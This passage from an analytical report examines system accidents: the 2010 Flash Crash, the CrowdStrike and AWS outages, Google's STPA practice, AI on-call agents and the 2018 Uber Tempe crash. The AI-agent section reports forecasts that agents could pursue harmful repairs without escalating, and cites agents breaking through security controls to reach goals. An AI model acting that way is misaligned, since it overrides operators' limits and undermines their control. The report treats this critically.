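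Stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, added to the selling. Min and Borch (2022) point out in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* that one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Other traders cannot see these orders until they are triggered, so they cannot tell how many are waiting.

When firms stopped trading, there were fewer buyers, so each sale moved the price further and more programs reached the point at which they had to stop. Selling and stopping each protected the firm that did it but increased the danger for the others. Snook had already described coupling that changes with the situation. In northern Iraq it changed because the helicopters flew somewhere unusual, whereas in the market the programs' own reactions tightened it. A fixed position on Perrow's chart cannot show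 this change.

### The five-second pause

Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the CME's safeguard pauses trading when a run of stop-loss orders would move the E-mini price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does at the start of the day. For five seconds on 6 May, the fast traders could not trade contracts with one another, and no new fall in price could set off more sales. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to provide the missing orders.

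The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. Since the pause did not remove the large seller, it probably worked by giving buyers time to return, which is what slack is supposed to do. Five seconds is a long time for programs that react in millionths of a second, though it would be very little for an engineer woken by an alarm. The price might still have recovered without the pause, since it had already fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters.

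Pauses at the New York Stock Exchange were less successful. The E-mini traded only on the CME's platform, but the same share could trade on many exchanges. When New York slowed trading in a falling share, orders went to other exchanges that might have even fewer buyers. CME Group gave the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had reopened. CME had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked better, but the regulators also concluded that pauses needed to cover every exchange. A trial rule introduced that summer stopped trading in a share throughout the United States for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

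The firms' own pauses had the opposite effect from the CME's. A pause on the whole market stops buyers and sellers together, whereas a firm that pauses alone withdraws its offers to buy while everyone else can go on selling.

### Who caused the crash?

The regulators described the fund's sale as the start of the crash but attributed much of the damage to interactions between the programs. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". The regulators' report did not name the fund, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to a newspaper account reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The company denied disrupting the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it argued that the E-mini had risen during its sale. The E-mini did rise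 during the last six minutes of the sale, but not during the first thirteen.

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They grouped the accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash and compared each group's second-by-second trading on those days with its trading on 6 May. The fast traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had before it, while slower dealers responded differently. As in northern Iraq, a habit that was harmless on ordinary days became dangerous when the situation changed.

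Kirilenko and colleagues changed their study's wording about blame over the years. In 2011 they concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by their response to the selling. In the 2014 version, they wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the abstract of the 2017 version, they wrote only that the traders' trading pattern did not change. The study's findings are not independent support for the official report, which relied partly on an early version of the analysis. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

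Fortune's *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 ‘flash crash’* (2015) reported that in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors announced that they had charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, with helping to cause it. Sarao practised "spoofing", in which traders place orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. One of his programs typically placed five large sell orders just above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that nobody was likely to accept them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he switched this program on about 14 times on 6 May 2010. While it ran, its orders averaged more than 20% of all sell orders in the order book.

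Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. He admitted that his fake orders had moved E-mini prices, but the facts in his plea agreement do not state that he caused the crash. Prosecutors said at the time that he had contributed to the instability that led to it (Fortune, 2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed". In 2020, after he had helped the government identify other market cheats, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

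Each of these suspected causes was also present at times when the market did not crash.

| Suspected cause | Present without a crash |
|---|---|
| The fund's large sale | After the pause, when the program sold faster and the price rose |
| High-frequency trading | On the three previous days, with the same response to prices |
| Sarao's fake orders | On 4 and 5 May, and on many days until 2014 |

None of the three was therefore enough to cause the crash on its own, although any of them might have been necessary. To find out, an investigator would have to rerun the afternoon without the fund or without Sarao, and reproduce how every other program would have reacted. This can't be done from trading records, which show only how each program reacted to the actual prices, not how it would have reacted to different ones. The firms could have explained their own programs but not how all the programs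 interacted.

A court can still convict Sarao, because spoofing is illegal whether or not it causes a crash. Assigning responsibility for the crash itself is harder, and the same difficulty would arise under European incident rules that assume one responsible system.

### Where the two theories fit

Min and Borch used the crash to revisit the argument between Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. With colleagues, they conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, mostly at firms that trade by computer. They also studied Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose trading strategies came from a machine-learning system. They interviewed 18 of its people, visited three times and read its incident reports.

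They found that normal accident theory fits the market as a whole, where thousands of programs react to each other too fast for people to intervene, and that high reliability theory fits some of the firms within it. In February 2017, for example, a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables that Tyler Capital used to monitor its trading in the United States. The network provider had laid them far apart so that one accident would not break both. The firm's computer near Chicago could still trade, and staff had a slower way to watch it. The head of trading decided that the slower monitoring was not good enough and used the "kill switch", which cancels a firm's outstanding orders. Staff then checked every order and reviewed their response.

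This caution fits Weick's habits well, but the response took almost 30 minutes. In 2012 a faulty program at another firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Min and Borch conclude that a reliable firm also needs automatic safeguards, because people cannot respond as fast as the programs.

Min and Borch's most important finding is that reliable firms can make the market less stable. On 6 May, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data for several shares ran more than 20 seconds late on average, while the data it sold directly to firms were only slightly late. Careful firms compared the two and automatically stopped trading when they differed, which removed more buyers. The regulators did not think these stoppages played a dominant part in the crash. Min and Borch cite later research that disputes this, but their argument does not depend on that research, because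 firms also withdrew when price moves or losses exceeded their limits.

On 6 May 2010, many of the firms' automatic risk controls worked as intended and still did harm, which is also a problem for the Swiss cheese model. *From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) applies the model to flash crashes and counts such controls among five layers of defence, each with weaknesses that can line up. An investigator who looks only for these weaknesses could miss harm done by controls that did not fail.

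Min and Borch have stronger evidence about the market than about the firms. Tyler Capital agreed to be named and hoped to set a standard for its industry, and Min and Borch acknowledge that it had probably gone further than most firms. They also describe automated markets as tightly coupled in general, but they cite estimates of about 14 small flash crashes on an average trading day, most of which pass almost unnoticed. This suggests that the market usually has enough slack to contain them.

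One remedy Min and Borch suggest is to require market makers, firms that receive benefits from an exchange for always offering to buy and sell, to stay in the market when prices fall. In 2021 the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal day. CME's Amsterdam exchange also excused them during extreme volatility, when they may be needed most. But Min and Borch accept that a stricter duty would still have to let firms use the kill switch. A firm that cannot properly monitor its orders, as happened to Tyler Capital when it lost its cables, may do more harm by staying.

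## Cloud outages of 2024 and 2025 and hidden dependencies between software services

The trading programs of 2010 belonged to rival firms and affected each other only through prices and orders. Most large companies now depend on other firms' software much more directly, renting computers, databases and security tools from a few suppliers. Each supplier builds many of its services on top of its other services. In July 2024 and October 2025, failures at two of these suppliers disrupted customers around the world. Both published detailed reports on the failures.

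### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, watches a company's computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike tests each new version of this program extensively. Between versions, it sends out small data files that describe new attacks, so it can respond to them without changing the program. Falcon's interpreter compares activity on the computer with the patterns in these files.

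CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of pattern introduced that February. The definition listed 21 fields, but the program gave the interpreter only 20 values. This did no harm while the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the interpreter did not look up the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific pattern in that field. The interpreter then tried to look up the 21st value, read past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed the computer.

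CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mismatch:

- All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- A stress test used a pattern that matched any value.
- Several earlier files had worked on customers' computers, but they also had wildcards there.
- A validator checked the new file against the definition, which wrongly promised 21 values.
- The interpreter did not check the length of the list before reading from it.

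The Swiss cheese model describes this outage well, but it can make the checks look more independent than they were. The validator relied on the same wrong number that had caused the problem, so it could not have found the error however reliably it ran. The earlier files had worked with a wildcard, which did not show that a file without one would work. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike developed a check that compares the two numbers when engineers build the program.

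The number of computers affected depended on how CrowdStrike released the file. The company had not staged the release, and more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains. This was a common-cause failure, in which the Windows computers failed together because they had received the same file, not because they brought each other down.

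CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group of machines first, waits, and then sends it to larger groups. If the first group had been 1% of those 8 million machines, the fault would have crashed about 80,000. A short wait would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, because a computer crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity. However, waiting leaves customers in the later groups exposed to new attacks for longer. CrowdStrike also lets customers choose when to take these files, so each customer has to weigh the risk of a faulty file against the risk of a new attack.

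### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in its Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025 and took about 14 and a half hours to recover. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of other sites and apps failed, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of Amazon's own services use. Programs reach it by a name, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two kinds of program that keep these address records up to date. The Planner regularly writes a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, each take the latest plan and copy it into the records.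 Amazon runs three so that updates continue if one fails.

That night, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then ran into unusual delays as it worked through the records.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
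4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the record lost all its addresses.

This was a race condition, like the one in the Therac-25 at Tyler. In both cases, a program checked a condition once, at the start of a task, and the result was out of date by the time the program relied on it.

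The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They found the source of the problem at 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began, and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, said in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025* that the records had long machine-generated identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed tired people working at night.

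The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticizes Amazon's summary for overlooking why the outage took so long to resolve. The addresses were missing for 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage. Part of the delay came from the effects on other services, which occupied engineers for most of the remaining 12 hours.

One of these was EC2, which rents out virtual servers. Its management program holds a lease on each physical machine and checks the machine every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. During the outage, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, so many leases needed renewing that the attempts timed out before they finished.

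Suppose, for illustration, that the program can renew 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of up to 5,000. If 50,000 machines are waiting, most attempts expire before the program finishes them and go back into the queue, so the program stays busy but makes little progress. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 they began limiting new requests and restarting the management computers, which emptied the queues, and all the leases were restored by 5:28.

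EC2 then had a backlog of network settings, so new servers started before they could communicate. This disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic across many servers and regularly test whether each one works. The tests failed on healthy equipment, which the system removed from service and then restored when the next test succeeded. The repeated switching overloaded the testing system and triggered an automatic safeguard that removed more capacity. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned the safeguard off at 9:36. As in the Flash Crash, a protective reaction had reduced capacity when it was already short.

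### Modular software without slack

Both systems were modular by a programmer's standards. CrowdStrike could change its attack descriptions without changing the program that read them. Amazon's services did not need to know how DynamoDB worked inside. They called it by name, as Stevens and colleagues had recommended for modules in 1974, and lost access to it in October 2025 when the name stopped resolving to an address.

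In Perrow's sense, however, both were tightly coupled when they failed. CrowdStrike's bad file reached millions of computers without delay. Many Amazon services had no substitute for DynamoDB in Virginia, though some customers kept copies of their tables in other regions and could still use them while the main region was unreachable.

EC2's leases are harder to classify. They provided slack at first, since they took time to expire and their expiry did not affect running servers. But as the outage went on, more of them expired and recovery became harder. A short DynamoDB failure might have left EC2 with a queue it could clear on its own. How tightly two services are coupled therefore also depends on how long one can be without the other and still recover normally.

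Some of the dependencies were well hidden. A defect made Redshift, an Amazon data service, look up user groups in Virginia, so customers in every region were unable to use certain sign-in credentials for queries. Amazon's support website switched to another region as planned, but it locked out customers trying to report problems because a component holding account details returned invalid responses. The website's designers had allowed only for the component not responding.

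The dependence on DynamoDB was already known. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier outage in the same part of the United States that also spread to services built on DynamoDB. Engineers knew about the dependency but not how recovery would go, and Amazon has promised new tests of how EC2 restores its leases.

### FRAM and the Amazon outage

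The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) rests on Hollnagel's principle that ordinary variations "may combine in unexpected ways, leading to consequences that are disproportionally large" (quoted in Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb, 2021, *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*). The analyst divides the work into functions, which are things that people or machines do, and describes each by six aspects. The table applies these aspects to an Enactor as an illustration, since there appears to be no published FRAM analysis of the outage.

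| Aspect | Meaning | When an Enactor applies a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | The latest plan |
| Output | What it produces | Updated address records |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The plan is newer than the last one applied |
| Resource | What it needs while it runs | Amazon's DNS service |
| Control | What regulates it | A lock that only one Enactor can hold for each set of records |
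| Time | When it happens and how long it takes | Usually quick, but it retries until it succeeds |

Two functions are connected when the output of one is an aspect of the other. For example, the Planner's output is the Enactor's input. The analyst then considers how each output might vary (it could be early, late, missing or imprecise) and looks for variations that could combine.

In October 2025 the first Enactor ran late, while the Planner, the second Enactor and the clean-up ran on time. The delay alone would probably have done little lasting harm, because the next update would have replaced the old plan. Deleting old plans promptly was also harmless as long as no Enactor had fallen far behind. This time, the clean-up deleted the old plan that the late Enactor had applied, which emptied the DNS record.

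An analyst would also have to fill in the six aspects for the clean-up. Its precondition should be that the plan it is about to delete is not in use. The clean-up instead judged this by the plan's age, which is a good guide only if every Enactor keeps up. The analyst might have found this gap before the outage, but it is much easier to find once one knows that the clean-up mattered. FRAM has no rule for when to stop adding detail, and a service like DynamoDB has a very large number of functions.

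Calling the first fault a "race condition" is shorter than a FRAM analysis and about as useful. FRAM adds more to the account of the recovery, when programs renewed leases, started servers and tested equipment much as their designers intended, but in unusual numbers or in an awkward order. But FRAM needs information about ordinary operation that outsiders rarely have. AWS attributes the first Enactor's delay to repeated attempts to update records, but does not explain in its summary why there were so many.

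Farooqi and colleagues interviewed or ran discussion groups with 29 safety experts, most of them from outside the software industry. The participants valued the detailed recommendations FRAM could produce, but some called it slow and complicated, and some did not understand the ideas behind it. The slowness is a particular problem for software, because a team may change the design before the analysis is finished.

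### Dark debt

Programmers take on "technical debt" when they use a shortcut that will make later work harder. They know about it when they create it, and can find it in the code and remove it. *Winter storm STELLA*, a 2017 report by SNAFUcatchers, a group of software companies and researchers at Ohio State University, proposed a second kind called "dark debt", which exists in the interactions between parts. Nobody can find it by examining the parts separately, and it becomes visible only when something fails. The name alludes to dark matter, which astronomers detect only by its effects.

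About 20 people at a workshop in New York compared three failures from their companies' systems. In one, a server became so slow that simple commands took minutes, because a separate program that collected logs had almost stopped accepting messages. This would not normally have mattered much, but the company had also installed a tool that recorded every command an engineer typed. The tool tried to write each command to the blocked log before letting it run, which slowed the engineers' attempts to diagnose the problem. Both the log collector and the recording tool had sensible purposes, and the damage came from the dependency between them.

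SNAFUcatchers also noticed "strange loops", in which a system depends on the function it provides. Amazon's engineers had deliberately avoided one. According to Howard, other teams at Amazon coordinate such work with locks stored in DynamoDB, but DynamoDB's own repair system could not rely on DynamoDB, so his team stored its locks in the DNS records. Each set of records had its own lock, and the team chose not to coordinate across them because that would have complicated the system. The design avoided a dangerous dependency, but two Enactors could still work from different plans at the same time.

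The Amazon outage is a good example of dark debt, but the CrowdStrike outage is a poor one because anyone who compared the definition with the program could have seen that the definition specified 21 inputs and the program supplied only 20. It may have been possible to find Amazon's fault beforehand too. Howard's lessons from the outage included formal modelling, in which engineers describe a design mathematically and use a program to check the possible orders of events. If such a model can reproduce the race, someone could have built it before October.

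SNAFUcatchers expected critics to argue that better design, review and testing would prevent these failures, and replied that companies had already used these methods on the systems that failed. This is evidence that the methods missed the faults, but not that no method could find them. The definition of dark debt is also a problem, as Perrow would recognise, because an analyst can identify dark debt only after a failure and can then always say that nobody saw it coming.

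### Google's experience with STPA

Google has looked for such interactions in advance using STPA, Leveson's method of asking when each command in a system would be unsafe. Falzone and Sloss (2024) explain in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that the company's usual diagrams had become too large to search for flaws and were almost always incomplete or out of date. STPA lets engineers start with a few controllers and add detail only where a loss seems possible.

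An outage from 2021 illustrates the method. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and an automatic program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota. That year the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a quota below what the service needed. As a precaution, the system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone, so nobody knew they had that time. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

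Engineers had concentrated on calculating the quota correctly and understood less about how the system measured usage. Falzone and Sloss found that teams elsewhere also often knew more about a system's commands than about its feedback. They report that STPA has revealed "hundreds of scenarios" in some of Google's most complex systems, that each analysis took engineer-weeks, and that teams fixed problems before they led to outages. They do not say how many analyses this took, how many of the scenarios were serious, or what the work cost.

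A smaller example shows more clearly what STPA adds. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes a planned system for adding road closures to Google Maps. It would compare each new file of closures with the previous one and add whatever had changed. Everyone who had reviewed the design approved of it. Klein then asked the developers to spend an hour and a half trying STPA, and they found about three gaps.

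One gap was in handling failed updates. Suppose a parade appears in the second file, but the program fails to add it to the map. The third file also contains the parade, so the program finds no change and does not try again. The parade remains missing from the map, and drivers are routed into it. The design treated the previous file as the current state of the map, much as Amazon's Enactor relied on an earlier check. In Leveson's terms, both programs had a process model that no longer matched the system they controlled.

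Google's engineers have also changed the method. Klein avoids ranking losses by probability, because estimates are poor without many examples. He considers how many ways a loss could happen and, above all, how much it would cost to prevent. Snover contrasts this with the stricter approach used for nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where designers have to address every scenario. Google's version helps a commercial team decide what to fix first, but a rare problem that is expensive to prevent could stay at the bottom of the list for years.

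All of this evidence comes from people who promote STPA inside Google, and none of it compares STPA with another method given the same amount of time. The road-closure case is still persuasive on a small scale, because an ordinary review had already approved the design. Google says on its website that it is "exploring" the accident model behind STPA. In March 2026, its staff also helped teach the method in a workshop exercise on software outages (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*).

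### AI agents on call

Many companies keep engineers on call to deal with outages. Boris Tane argues that AI agents should respond first, and he has founded a company based on this idea. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. In Tane's proposal, which Hochstein (2026) quotes in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agents would investigate alerts, fix what they could, and wake a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already gathered.

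There is a good case for this. An agent can read thousands of log entries at any hour without getting tired, and unreadable record names should hinder it less than they hindered Amazon's engineers. Howard himself recommended Amazon's AI assistant for analysing logs. Hochstein adds a theoretical argument from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby that a controller must be more complex to handle a wider range of situations. Simple automation can restart a failed program, but an agent might handle a problem that nobody wrote a rule for.

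Hochstein worries about the same complexity, since he regards agents as the most complex software people have built, and putting them on call makes them part of the system that engineers have to understand. He expects them to resolve many incidents, but he also expects that one day they will misjudge a difficult one, keep trying repairs that make it worse, and bring in people late or not at all. The engineers would then face the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs, and agents that were still acting. He thinks better models might not help, because more capable agents may be harder to predict. His main evidence is OpenAI's account of agents that broke through security controls to reach their goals, which few human colleagues would have done.

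Hochstein is making a forecast and does not cite a case in which an on-call agent has done this, but simpler automation has come close. During the Amazon outage, the connection errors stopped only after engineers turned off the load balancers' automatic safeguard. The companies in the STELLA report also had mixed results with automated help during incidents, but that was in 2017, before agents built on language models existed.

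A company could limit the danger by letting agents investigate but not change anything. In Amazon's case this might have shortened the 50 minutes it took to find the missing addresses, and perhaps the nearly two hours between DynamoDB's return and the first effective repair to EC2. It would have helped less with the hours of restarting, limiting requests and clearing backlogs, which required someone to act. An agent with permission to act could have saved more time, but EC2's failure to renew its leases was new to Amazon, and Tane wants agents to pass new problems to a person. His proposal therefore depends on agents recognising such problems before trying to fix them.

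## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and investigating a learned component

Tane's on-call agents would have to notice when a problem was beyond them and pass it to a person in time. A self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, depended on a similar handover on the night of 18 March 2018. The car, a Volvo to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and software, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down.

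The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, had the car's record of what its software detected and planned. Investigators could use it to reconstruct the crash almost to the tenth of a second, but they could not fully explain why the software kept mistaking Herzberg for something else.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes software that worked in stages. After cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected an object, the software labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, it expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. An "other"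 object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between that lane and stationary |
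| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the software kept discarding them. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

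The software now detected an emergency, but it held back braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator during that second. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

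Removing the one-second delay would probably not have prevented the collision. Uber capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Going from no braking to the maximum took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2 seconds left before impact. It was already slowing gently for a turn, and by a rough calculation, braking at once within these limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 mph. That might have saved the pedestrian's life, but the software needed to predict her path sooner to avoid hitting her.

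### The operator and the missing safeguards

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

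She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her inattention a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a machine closely because it seldom fails. Researchers had found this in air traffic control, aviation and shipping, so Uber could have expected it. A better system can make the problem worse, because the person watching it has less to do.

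Uber had also removed several safeguards:

- The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber turned off while its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.
- Test cars had carried two employees until about five months before the crash. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.
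- A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.
- Uber's self-driving group had over 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in the field.

The Swiss cheese model fits this part of the accident well, and an investigator could apply it without knowing how the software recognised objects.

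### The labels nobody explained

Investigators could check the operator's statements against independent records. She said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input, and her streaming account showed that the programme had been playing throughout the trip. They had no independent record of how the software had classified Herzberg. Uber supplied that data, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Uber's chief of staff as a member of the group that examined the automation. Volvo's own recorders confirmed the car's speed and movements but could not confirm the software's classifications.

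The NTSB gives two accounts of why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The first is that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. This explains the wrong predicted path better than the wrong label, because the NTSB states elsewhere in the report that the software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could even predict that they would cross if it labelled them consistently, but it was not designed to assume in advance that they might. The second account is that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. This is true, but it does not explain why the software labelled her a "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and a "bicycle" at 2.6.

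The NTSB does not describe how the labelling component worked internally. It mentions machine learning as part of developing such systems, and developers usually train this kind of component on examples. If Uber's was a learned model, its labels were opaque in Burrell's third sense, and investigators could not explain them from a log of its outputs. The published timeline gives the label at each moment but not how close the software came to labelling Herzberg a pedestrian. The bicycle, her dark clothes and the poor light are all plausible causes of the mislabelling, but nobody has shown which of them mattered.

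A re-enactment might have narrowed this down. Four days after the crash, police returned to the road at night with the same car to test what a human driver could have seen. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood along Herzberg's route with a bicycle, and another officer at the wheel could see her from 637 feet before the point of impact. Repeated trials with and without a suspected cause can show whether it changes a model's choice, but the NTSB reports no similar test of the software with and without the bicycle.

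Uber reran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software and reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. But the new version differed from the old one in several ways, so the result does not show which change helped. Uber also had an interest in showing that it had fixed the problem.

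### Whether the gap affected the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations, and none of them depended on knowing why the software chose its labels. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It asked the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require and evaluate safety reports from companies testing automated cars. It also asked Arizona to approve each company's plan before testing began, and an association of state officials to encourage other states to do the same.

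Uber's main repairs did not require explaining the labels either. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, allows for jaywalking, and brakes without the delay. Uber also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. An engineer can make all of these changes knowing only that a component will sometimes be wrong. Investigators of opaque software may therefore be able to inspect the design around a learned component even when they cannot inspect the component itself.

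Without knowing what confused the software, nobody could say whether it would also fail to recognise someone pushing a shopping trolley or a wheelchair. The NTSB admitted that a standard measure of how well such a system perceives its surroundings was hard to devise, which was one reason it wanted regulators to judge a company's safety plan as a whole. But a company with a good plan may still have a car that recognises people poorly.

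### Epistemic accidents

The sociologist John Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, challenged the idea that every technological failure results from an error someone could in principle have foreseen. He called the exceptions epistemic accidents, a category that might seem to suit learned components. These accidents happen when engineers rely on a belief that is false but reasonable given what is known at the time. The safety engineer Squair (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, explained that engineering knowledge depends on theories and assumptions as well as facts, and these may prove "not quite good enough". Checking that everyone followed procedure would not reveal the danger in advance, because the procedures rest on the same belief.

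Downer's example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. In 1988 a large section of the roof tore off the Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had expected any crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and release the cabin pressure safely, but many small cracks joined up instead. Even this example is open to dispute, since the official investigation blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage.

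Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, epistemic accidents do not require several failures to combine. A single false belief can cause one, and can cause the same accident again wherever engineers rely on that belief. But engineers can also learn from these accidents. Downer's *Rational Accidents* extends the argument to nuclear reactors and other technologies that must almost never fail, whose tests and models cannot rule out undetected errors.

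Tempe mostly does not fit. Uber's design relied on at least four beliefs, and there was good reason beforehand to doubt three of them.

| Belief built into the design | Reason to doubt it before the crash |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians cross at crosswalks | Operators met jaywalkers routinely, and Uber trained them with moving dummies |
| An object with a new label can be treated as a new object | A review could have asked what happens when the label keeps changing |
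| A person watching alone will step in | Research had found that people are poor at monitoring automation |
| The software will recognise a person pushing a bicycle | None specific to this case, though engineers expected some mistakes |

The last belief comes closest to Downer's idea. No review of documents would have revealed that the software would switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" on that road. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Even an uneventful record of that length could not have shown that the cars were as safe as ordinary drivers, because Americans drive about 100 million miles for each road death. Still, Uber knew that its software would make some kind of mistake, and that was reason enough to keep the other safeguards.

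Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that closer examination of disasters usually shows that people knew about the danger but did not act on it. It also argues that good test scores for a model do not make the system around it safe. The Tempe crash supports both points. Accidents may therefore often be foreseeable to an organisation even when nobody could have foreseen the small surprises from a learned component that led to them. However, Landsberg was writing after the crash, and an inquiry that looks for ignored warnings will usually find some.

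In 2022 Carl Macrae, who studies risk in organisations, reanalysed the published reports on Tempe in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. He sorted the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. This is broader than asking whether the accident was epistemic, because a gap in knowledge can be one of several contributors. Macrae worked from public reports, so he could not supply the missing information about the labels.

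### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can protect it by absorbing the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. The operator may be blamed despite having had little control over the system. One of her examples was Three Mile Island, where the reactor's manufacturer blamed the control room crew.

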